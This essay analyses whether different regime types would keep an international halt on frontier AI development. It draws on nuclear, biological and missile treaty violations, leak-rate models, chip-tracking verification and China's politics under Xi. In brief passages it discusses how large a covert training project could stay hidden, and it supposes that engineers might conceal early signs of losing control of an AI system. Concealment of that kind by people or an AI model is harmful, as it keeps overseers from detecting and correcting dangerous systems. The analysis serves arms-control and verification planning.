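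A ruler who signed a twenty-year halt at 68 would be 88 when it ended, so the halt would very probably have to survive a succession. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler has a 1.5% chance each year of abandoning the halt, and the successor a 30% chance of dropping it on taking over. The country would then have a 52% chance of keeping the halt for twenty years, compared with 74% if there were no succession. The real risk at succession is unlikely to be small, given that new leaders with different backers were more likely to abandon alliances in non-democracies.

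### Constraints that take decades to work

If unchecked rulers are the problem, autocracies that check their leaders should keep treaties better. Alexandros Tokhi, also writing in the Comparative Politics Newsletter, tested this in the Middle East by examining compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. Autocracies whose institutions had constrained the ruler for at least 35 years had a predicted 70% probability of compliance. For regimes with few limits on the ruler, it was 46% for the chemical and biological conventions. The difference was larger for the nuclear treaty.

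Tokhi also found better compliance where several factions competed over policy and where a larger part of the economy depended on trade. He uses this to explain Iran's record. Politicians who wanted more foreign trade gained control of nuclear policy in 2003, stopped enriching uranium and corrected earlier violations. Conservatives who cared less about trade later took over, and compliance got worse. After Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013, the pro-trade faction regained some influence and Iran agreed to freeze part of its nuclear program. So factions can restrain a leader, but a commitment that depends on one faction can weaken when that faction loses power, much as it could in a democracy.

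Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, also suggests that democracies' apparent advantage in keeping treaties may have come from studies treating all autocracies alike. Some autocracies may also have the constraints that make a promise believable. However, Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation*, found negligible differences between autocracies in 1,567 documents from world trade talks between 2000 and 2012. Their study measured how often two countries took a common position, rather than whether they kept their promises.

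A parliament or party that exists on paper may not constrain anyone. Jensen and his co-authors asked international investors whether parliaments in autocracies affected the risk that a government would seize their property. Only 1% thought parliaments reduced the risk, and 38% thought they increased it. When Jensen raised the subject in interviews, investors and insurers mostly reacted with surprise or laughter. Foreign governments negotiating a halt would have to ask who had stopped the ruler from doing something, and how recently.

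More autocracies have come under the control of one person. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), an article by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS and elsewhere, reports that personalist regimes made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010. Part of the rise came from the collapse of party-based regimes around the end of the Cold War, which left personalist regimes as a larger share of the remaining autocracies. The data stop in 2010, but the article cites Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Nicaragua under Daniel Ortega as signs that the trend continued. Blattman and colleagues add that Vladimir Putin in Russia and Xi Jinping in China have been removing checks on their power.

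A decades-long halt would be exposed to this trend. The constrained autocracies in Tokhi's study took 35 years to reach their level of reliability, and a determined leader can remove constraints much faster than that. A state could sign as a democracy or a party-based autocracy and be under personalist rule ten years later.

### Personal rule and nuclear weapons

To study the spread of nuclear weapons, Way and Weeks compared personalist regimes with all other governments between 1946 and 2009. Researchers had agreed for years that the type of government hardly mattered. Way and Weeks thought this was a mistake caused by grouping all autocracies together when comparing them with democracies.

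They measured personal rule with an index of eight questions, using answers that Barbara Geddes had collected about autocracies up to 1999:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
- Do country specialists regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp for the leader's decisions?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
- If there is a supporting party, does the leader choose most members of its top committee?
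- Was the first leader's successor, or is the likely heir, from the same family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has the leader disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to the leader personally?
- Has the regime murdered, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions, tribes, religions or ethnic groups?
- If the leader came from the military, has the leader shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

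The data for later years had to come from an update that classified regimes without giving the separate answers. The index can give different results for leaders of the same party. Mao counts as personalist but Jiang Zemin does not, and Stalin counts as personalist but Khrushchev does not.

Historians often can't say exactly when a nuclear program began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates, one compiled by Way and Sonali Singh and the other by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. They counted each country once for every year until it acquired a nuclear weapon.

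| List of program dates | Personalist regime-years spent pursuing weapons | Regime-years of all other governments | Adjusted odds for personalist regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way | 7% | 2.1% | 4.95 times as high |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% | 2.7% | 6.11 times as high |

The adjusted odds allow for a country's land borders, military and industrial resources, income per person, and the time since it last pursued a weapon. They also leave out countries with economies smaller than any that ever started a program. Way and Weeks reported these odds in their 2012 draft, and in the published version, *Making It Personal* (2014), they also concluded that personalist regimes were "substantially more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons.

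The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Based on the draft's standard errors, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 20 with the first list of dates, and from about 1.1 to 33 with the second. The finding held under many changes to the analysis, including dropping North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

Slow programs could have inflated the figures. Libya counted as pursuing a nuclear weapon for more than thirty years without getting one, while a more efficient state would have succeeded and left the data. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programs started. In one version of that analysis, a personalist regime was 2.49 times as likely as other regimes to start a program in a given year. The data included only 15 to 17 starts, depending on the list used, and in some versions the result was not statistically significant by the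 usual standard.

If the same ratio applied to a halt, a state with a 1% yearly risk of breaking it would have an 82% chance of lasting twenty years, and a personalist state with 2.49 times that risk would have a 60% chance. The ratio may not apply, because Way and Weeks measured which countries wanted nuclear weapons, and many countries in their data had never promised to forgo them. The American and Soviet programs, for example, began more than twenty years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

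Another explanation is that these countries were in danger. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm promise of protection decide they need the bomb. Many personalist rulers lead states of the second kind. Way and Weeks partly allow for danger by counting land borders, which a ruler does not choose. They leave alliances and past conflicts out of their main models because personalist rule may cause a country to lose allies and enter conflicts. Adjusting for those would hide some of the effect they wanted to measure. The result remained when they added several measures of conflict.

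### Would AI protect a ruler?

Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want nuclear weapons largely for regime security, meaning the survival of the ruler's government rather than the safety of the country. A ruler who fears a foreign invasion could build a strong army, but competent generals might use it in a coup. Saddam Hussein worried about this so much that he restricted communication among his senior officers. A nuclear program gives power to scientists, who are less likely to attempt a coup, and a finished bomb makes foreigners more careful about intervening.

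AI could be even more attractive to such a ruler than nuclear weapons, because it might also help against enemies at home. Most dictators lose power to regime insiders or their own security forces. Nuclear weapons are useless against a coup plot, but AI systems that read everyone's messages might identify potential plotters before they contact each other. Autonomous weapons might also reduce a ruler's dependence on soldiers. In Egypt in 2011, the army's refusal to shoot protesters ensured President Hosni Mubarak's fall.

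A halt that capped training runs would still let a government use face recognition or search messages with existing models. A ruler would therefore have reason to break it only for something that required a more advanced system. That might be running the security services with very few people, or defending against better-armed countries. The reasons to want such a system are less clear than the reasons to want a bomb, whose effects everyone understands.

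Fear for the regime could also be a reason to keep to a halt. A ruler who expected the United States to win an AI race might value a halt as protection against an American superintelligence that could disarm or overthrow the government. Building a superintelligence at home would also be risky, because the ruler would have to trust the engineers who controlled it, and if people who favour a halt are right about the danger, the engineers might not control it for long. The motive that Way and Weeks describe would therefore threaten a halt most when a personalist ruler expected the system to obey and to be ready before a rival's.

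### Three rulers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, ten years before Saddam Hussein became president, so he inherited the commitment. He never withdrew from the treaty, but secretly pursued a nuclear weapon. His interest in the program rose and fell, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, describes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016). Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981 made him more determined to get a weapon, but he often put the war with Iran and threats to his rule first. In 1990, at a sensitive moment for the program, he invaded Kuwait, apparently because of Iraq's economic troubles. The war that followed led to inspections and sanctions that ended the program for good, so Saddam's misjudgement did much more to stop it than the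 treaty had.

Iraq's compliance did not protect Saddam Hussein. In 2003 the American government thought he had revived his weapons programs, and it invaded. Inspectors later found no nuclear program. A ruler with a record of cheating may get little credit for stopping, which would give him less reason to stop.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, although both lists of dates put the start of its nuclear program a few years earlier. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium, but suspended the decision a day before it took effect. Kim Il Sung, who had ruled since the 1940s, died in July 1994. Three months later, under his son Kim Jong Il, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel and two reactors. The succession did not prevent a deal, probably because power stayed within the family.

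The agreement broke down in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. Members must give three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. It tested its first weapon in 2006. Kim Jong Il could keep paying for the program while many North Koreans starved, because nobody at home could make him spend the money on food. But personal rule was only part of the cause. The reactors were also far behind schedule, and President George W. Bush was much more hostile to North Korea than Bill Clinton, who had made the agreement. Some experts attribute North Korea's determination to the fall of Saddam Hussein, but that cannot explain the withdrawal, which came two months before the invasion of Iraq.

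Gaddafi was already trying to get a nuclear weapon when Libya ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, according to Singh and Way's dates. In December 2003 he announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and let inspectors in. No parliament had to approve the decision, and nobody in the government could block it. An American president who wanted to dismantle a comparable program would have had to persuade members of Congress, the armed forces and the companies that built it.

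Gaddafi gave up less than it might appear when he abandoned his weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the program was failing and that Gaddafi had been trying to rejoin the world economy since the 1990s. He ended it as part of a wider improvement in relations with the United States and Britain. The threat of force may have helped persuade him, since American troops had just removed Saddam. A ruler whose AI companies were close to the frontier would have much more to lose by halting their work.

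Gaddafi's fate after he disarmed may discourage other rulers from following his example. In 2011 Libyans rebelled, NATO aircraft intervened on their side, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials said that Libya had been foolish to disarm. Way and Weeks similarly suggest that foreign efforts to remove dictators may make other personalist rulers more determined to get nuclear weapons. A personalist ruler asked to join a halt might reasonably want to know what would protect the regime afterwards, and foreign governments could find it hard to promise protection to someone their own voters despised.

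### When the ruler's program is badly run

Personalist rulers are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but they are often bad at building them. Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi and Libyan programs through documents and interviews with people who had worked in or around them. The rulers of both countries had weakened the state to keep power in their own hands, so they lacked the institutions to run a complicated project. In Libya, laboratories stood empty when the program was supposed to be growing. Some staff didn't come to work because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs.

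Iraq's nuclear program came much closer to success, but its scientists pursued technologies they liked even when these produced no results. The program's managers hid big failures and delays from Saddam. He knew he wasn't getting the full story but had no way to check.

Training a model beyond the limit takes good engineers, reliable power and honest reports about what is working, and an insecure ruler may find all of these hard to get. A halt that only had to last five years might therefore survive attempts to break it by a government like Gaddafi's, even without much help from inspectors.

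The protection looks much weaker over several decades. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China also count as personalist in Way and Weeks's index, and by Singh and Way's dates they acquired nuclear weapons after about four and nine years of trying, respectively. So personal rule can coexist with a capable bureaucracy. North Korea took about 26 years, but a halt might have to last that long. A secret AI project could also become easier as training methods improved, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Braut-Hegghammer warns that other personalist rulers could be more determined than Saddam and Gaddafi were.

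Bad management also makes a government worse at enforcing a halt. If Saddam couldn't find out what his own nuclear scientists were doing, a similar ruler would struggle to find out whether a company had moved some of its chips to an undeclared building.

Incompetence may also make an AI project more dangerous once it gets going. A badly run nuclear program usually fails to produce a bomb, but a badly run AI project with enough stolen research and computing power might produce a very capable system that its builders did not understand. If the engineers feared their ruler as much as Saddam's scientists feared him, they might hide the first signs that they were losing control of the system.

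## Hidden programs and who can keep one secret

A state that leaves a halt openly warns its rivals. If it cheats in secret, they may leave their own chips idle while it builds a forbidden system. By the time they find out, it may be too late to restart their own development or put pressure on the violator.

Other governments need to discover a secret project before it finishes. If spies and inspectors together have a 30% chance each year of finding one, a project that needs three years has a 34% chance of finishing undiscovered, and one that needs ten years has a 3% chance. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, those figures rise to 73% and 35%. A government that keeps secrets well is therefore most dangerous when it can finish a project quickly.

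### What brings a secret program to light

In a democracy, journalists can publish what officials tell them, legislators can ask where money went, and judges can order a ministry to hand over documents. Officials who reveal a secret program may go to prison, but their families are usually safe. In an autocracy, someone who wants to expose a program usually has to leave the country first, so whistleblowers tend to be defectors who talk to a foreign intelligence service.

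The type of government matters less for other ways of finding a hidden program. Satellites can photograph dictatorships and democracies equally well. Inspectors can go wherever the treaty and the host government allow, though what staff tell them depends on the consequences they could face for talking.

Judges and legislators who oversee a democratic government may also help it keep secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' messages through a program called PRISM. Judges on a secret court had approved the program, and members of Congress's intelligence committees knew about it. A president could similarly try to run a forbidden AI project as a classified defence program.

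The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most members of Congress did not know its purpose. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. Soviet spies passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and Stalin knew about the project before Truman, who learned the details only after becoming president. For a halt, a rival discovering a hidden program matters more than the public discovering it, and an open society is easier to spy on.

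### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the largest known covert violation of an arms control treaty, and it began almost as soon as the treaty did. The convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the paperwork. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

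Soviet leaders had already decided to expand their own biological weapons program. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organization but also worked on weapons alongside the army's laboratories. By the late 1980s the whole program employed as many as 60,000 people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

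Western governments had early clues. American satellites photographed suspicious buildings in the 1970s, but the pictures could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A Russian émigré magazine reported the outbreak within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this explanation plausible through much of the 1980s.

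Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB and published their findings only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. With a free press and independent courts, the truth might have come out in months instead of more than a decade.

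Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the rest of the program after he defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to stop. Outsiders have never inspected the main military laboratories, and the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive program.

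Personalist rule does not explain the Soviet program. It continued under Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Gorbachev, in a party whose senior members had once removed Nikita Khrushchev. Their power to remove a leader did not stop the violation, because the few who knew about it either approved or kept quiet. The program was far larger than the nuclear program that Saddam Hussein hid in Iraq, which suggests that a well-organized party may be better than a suspicious strongman at running a large secret program.

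Several Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, but without inspections the Soviet government had no good way to confirm it. Governments that agreed to a halt could make the same mistake about each other's AI laboratories.

### The missile that Russia denied

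The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had much stronger verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each country watched the other do it. But the treaty allowed inspections for only thirteen years, so they ended in 2001. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

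According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. It did not publicly name the missile until 2017, by which time it believed Russia had deployed some. Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and that American missile defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. NATO formally endorsed the American accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the next year.

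The United States therefore took about five years to confront Russia and another six to leave the treaty. Much of the delay after 2013 came because the case was hard to prove. American officials did not want to reveal how they knew about the tests, so allies had to accept much of the case on trust, and Russia could keep denying the charge. A government that caught a rival breaking an AI halt would face the same choice between protecting its sources and convincing others.

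Barbara Geddes and her colleagues classify Russia since 1993 as personalist, yet its missile violation came to light sooner than the party-ruled Soviet Union's biological weapons violation. The difference probably has more to do with the weapons than with the governments. A missile has to fly, and other countries can track it, whereas biologists can do most of their work indoors. A secret AI project would fall somewhere in between, because the people could work anywhere but a large data centre is hard to hide.

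### Two democracies that broke the rules

Weimar Germany held free elections and had a lively press. It also broke the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. From 1925 German pilots trained in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and the army later tested tanks and poison gas at other Soviet sites.

The press and parliament exposed Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union fairly quickly. The *Manchester Guardian* reported on it in December 1926, and two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, described it in a speech to parliament. The government lost a confidence vote the next day. But the next government continued the cooperation, and the German flying school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933, after Hitler had come to power. The Allies withdrew their arms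 inspectors from Germany within two months of Scheidemann's speech.

Courts helped to protect the secret. In 1931 judges sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets, after his magazine had written about a hidden air force. Many Germans thought the treaty was unjust, so exposing a violation created little pressure to stop it. Voters might be more attached to a halt that their own government had freely signed. But if most of them came to see the halt as a foreign trick, a free press might reveal a violation without ending it.

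South Korea's violations were tiny by comparison and involved far less than the many kilograms of material a bomb would take. In 1982, under a military-backed government, scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In 2000, when the country was a democracy, scientists at a government institute used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%, which is close to weapons grade.

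Neither the press nor parliament uncovered the experiments. IAEA inspectors found traces of plutonium in 1997, but the full story emerged only in 2004, after South Korea had accepted stricter inspection rules and had to declare more of its past research. By then the earlier work had been secret for 22 years and the later work for four. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. If so, the laser experiments were a case of lax enforcement, and they show how a few researchers in a democracy can break an agreement with little chance that a journalist will notice.

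Democracies can hide small programs, and sometimes medium-sized ones that the public partly approves of. Neither kind resembles a program of 60,000 people that stayed secret for fourteen years.

### Counting the people who could talk

The number of people who know a secret may matter as much as the kind of government. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a simple model to test conspiracy claims, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In the model, each insider has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. With N insiders, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1−p)^N)), which is close to 1 − exp(−pNt) when pN is small.

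Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years, which gives p = 4.09×10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million insiders. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods gives a rate about sixty times higher.

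All three scandals are American, so the estimates don't directly apply to autocracies. The same method can give a rough figure for the Soviet biological program. With 60,000 insiders and 14.6 years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, the leak rate p is about 0.8×10⁻⁶, a fifth of the PRISM rate. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, has a version of the model that allows the number of insiders to change. The Soviet program took years to reach 60,000 people, and if it averaged 30,000, its leak rate would be about two-fifths of the PRISM rate.

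| Yearly leak rate per insider | 1,000 insiders, 10 years | 1,000 insiders, 20 years | 10,000 insiders, 10 years | 10,000 insiders, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in a million (Soviet program) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | 15% |
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 4% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 89% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The gap between the two American rates is much larger than the gap between PRISM and the Soviet program, so the comparison is weak evidence that autocracies keep secrets better. With only one exposure from each side, the rates could easily differ by chance. The PRISM rate is probably too low, because most NSA employees didn't know about the program. But Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and including those that never did would lower the rates.

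In the model, any leak is also enough to expose a secret program. But émigrés reported on Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government denied their reports for more than a decade. An autocracy's main advantage may be that it can discredit or silence the first few people who talk, while in a democracy the first leak encourages reporters to look for more.

For a halt, the model is most useful for estimating how large a secret project can be. Grimes calculates that, at the PRISM rate, a secret can involve at most 1,257 people if the chance of a leak is to stay below 5% for ten years, and at most 628 for twenty. A serious AI project might fit within those limits. A team of 500, about a tenth of the researchers at the top AI companies, would have a 2% chance of leaking in ten years.

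Rewards could raise the leak rate. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also guarantee asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which should matter most to people in autocracies. If such offers made each insider ten times as likely to talk, the chance of a leak from the team of 500 would rise from 2% to 18%, which is still low for a treaty to depend on.

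### What other countries could check

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" to mean that one party can attest to what another is doing. Under a halt, governments would mainly want to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and what people with the relevant skills are working on.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. So few companies can make advanced chips that inspectors could follow each new one from the factory. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at known data centres straight away. More discreet methods, such as chips that report their own location, would need further development to resist government tampering.

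*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The technical methods still have unsolved problems, but governments could set up a whistleblower program or begin interviews almost at once.

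| Check | What it could reveal | How much it depends on a free society |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Little, if foreign inspectors have access |
| Monitoring declared data centres | Forbidden training runs | Little, if foreign inspectors have access |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Not at all |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Somewhat, because the utility must be honest |
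| Interviews with researchers | Inconsistent accounts of their work | A lot, because they must be able to speak safely |
| Whistleblower programs | Secret projects and orders to cheat | A lot, unless insiders can escape abroad |
| Press, legislature and courts | Hidden budgets and broken laws | Almost entirely |

Whistleblower programs and interviews are among the methods governments could use soonest, but they are also among those that work worst in a closed country. According to Baker and colleagues, how well a whistleblower program works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie without getting caught. An autocracy can choose loyal people, watch them closely and keep their families in the country. An early halt would therefore probably leave the United States easier to check than China.

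Scher's options for monitoring researchers include software on work devices and secured offices, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression. An autocracy could set up such surveillance easily, but foreigners would have little reason to trust what its security services reported. In a democracy, researchers could sue over the same measures. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. Criminal penalties might deter companies and academics, but a state secretly breaking the halt would not prosecute its own scientists.

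A right to inspect can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. No member has ever made such a demand. Accusing another government hurts the accuser if the inspectors find nothing, and governments in a halt might hesitate to demand inspections for the same reason.

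### How large a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders could find most data centres with the power of 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly gets harder. They think other countries could not rule out a secret government data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

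A violator could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations with a data centre far smaller than that. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about three days. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would leave unmonitored in one place, would take about five years. Building a system well beyond today's frontier would take much more computing power, so the danger from a hidden cluster depends on how far its owners could improve their methods.

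The estimate of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It comes largely from one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out politics, including how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

Counting chips gives another estimate. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for most of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000, despite American export rules. Under a halt, the American and Chinese governments would both try to stop such smuggling, unless one of them was buying the chips or local officials protected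 the trade.

The AI Futures Project has made a similar estimate for the deal between the United States and China in its Plan A scenario. If China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to figures quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group. The range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

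The danger posed by a small hidden stock of chips depends on how long its owner has to use it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He treats this as a reason to finish within a decade or two. A five-year pause could probably tolerate a hidden stock of that size, but a thirty-year halt might not, especially if better training methods made the chips more useful each year.

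Research on those methods is even harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind two leading AI models required less computing power than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing which ideas work at scale would still require larger experiments, which would be easier to notice. He considers secret data centres the hardest verification problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding covert projects.

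Whistleblowers may become less useful as AI improves. Scher expects AI systems to do a much larger share of AI research within several years, and after that a secret project might need chips but very few people. With 50 insiders, the chance of exposure in ten years is 0.2% at the PRISM leak rate and 0.04% at the Soviet program's rate. Democracies would then lose most of the openness that comes from having many employees who are free to talk, and foreign governments would have to detect secret projects by finding their chips.

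## China as a party to a halt

No halt on frontier AI could last without China, whose companies could probably catch up within months if the United States stopped alone. China is hard to classify as a keeper of agreements. The Communist Party has about a hundred million members and governs through committees and regular congresses, as in a party-based autocracy. But Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012, has gathered much of the power that those committees used to share. China has kept some international promises well and broken others.

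### Party rule and personal rule

Mao Zedong ruled until his death in 1976. Deng Xiaoping and other survivors of that period wanted to stop anyone else from gaining so much power. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two five-year terms. Under unwritten rules that followed, members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, divided the main areas of policy among themselves, and leaders aged 68 or over retired at the party congress held every five years. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002, and Hu Jintao did so in 2012.

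In March 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency has little power. The more important jobs, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, never had formal term limits. But one person usually holds all three, so the presidential limit had helped to set a date for leaving the others.

Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022, aged 69, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67. Most observers regard the six men who now serve under Xi on the committee as loyal to him. Turnover has been even greater at the top of the armed forces, where by January 2026 the party had removed or begun investigating five of the six senior officers on the Central Military Commission formed in 2022.

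The index of personal rule that Way and Weeks used in their study of nuclear weapons offers a rough test. One of its eight questions applies only to leaders who came from the military. Informal answers to the other seven would look something like this:

| Question | Answer for Xi | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's favour? | Mostly yes | Top appointments in 2022 |
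| Is the Politburo a rubber stamp? | Unclear | It meets in private |
| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Mostly yes | The commission he chairs took sole command of the paramilitary police in 2018 |
| Does the leader choose most of the top committee? | Probably | His allies fill it |
| Is the likely heir from the leader's family or home group? | No sign of it | He has no obvious heir |
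| Has the leader disrupted the military hierarchy? | Arguably | A reorganization from 2015, then the purges |
| Has the regime imprisoned dissenting officers? | Arguably | Many convictions, officially for corruption |

These answers put Xi much closer to Mao, who counts as personalist on the index, than to Jiang, who does not. But several of the answers are guesses about private decisions, such as whether an officer jailed for corruption was punished for stealing, for being a rival, or for both.

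The standard datasets do little to distinguish Xi's China from Hu's. China's Polity score was −7 under Jiang and Hu, and it was still −7 in 2018, after the vote on term limits. Geddes, Wright and Frantz label China a party-based regime for the whole period since 1949, including Mao's rule. The yearly index of personalism in their 2018 book stops in 2010, two years before Xi took over.

China specialists disagree about how much has changed. Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former US diplomat, wrote in 2018 of a return to personalistic rule. Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), doubts that the earlier rules were ever strong. He thinks Jiang and Hu relied on alliances and on appointing their own people, as Xi does, but with less success. If Fewsmith is right, China's conduct before 2012 is poor evidence of how a constrained party behaves, because the constraints were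 weak then too.

But China is arguably not a purely personalist regime. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024), describe a leader who has strengthened the party as well as making it obey him. Party congresses still meet on schedule, and officials still work to five-year plans. Xi has not built a private army or promoted his daughter. Unlike Gaddafi, a personalist ruler who hollowed out the state, Xi has a large and capable bureaucracy. It could carry out a halt if he wanted one, but it could also run a secret program.

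Probably no one in the party could now remove Xi Jinping. Deng Xiaoping and other elderly leaders, whose authority did not depend on party rules, forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. No one holds that kind of authority over Xi. Public pressure can still matter. In December 2022 the government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks of street protests, at a time when the economy was also suffering. The policy was closely tied to Xi, and its sudden end shows how quickly a commitment can disappear when few people have to agree.

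### Who comes after Xi

Xi turned 73 in June 2026. If a twenty-year halt began in 2027, he would be about 94 when it ended, so a successor would almost certainly have to keep it.

The law gives little guidance on who would succeed Xi. If the president dies, the vice president takes over, but only as president. The party's Central Committee elects the general secretary and has no fixed order of succession. Xi could signal his choice by promoting a younger leader at the congress due in 2027, at the risk of creating a rival. If he died without a chosen successor, control of the army and police could decide the outcome, and foreign governments might not know for months whose promises counted.

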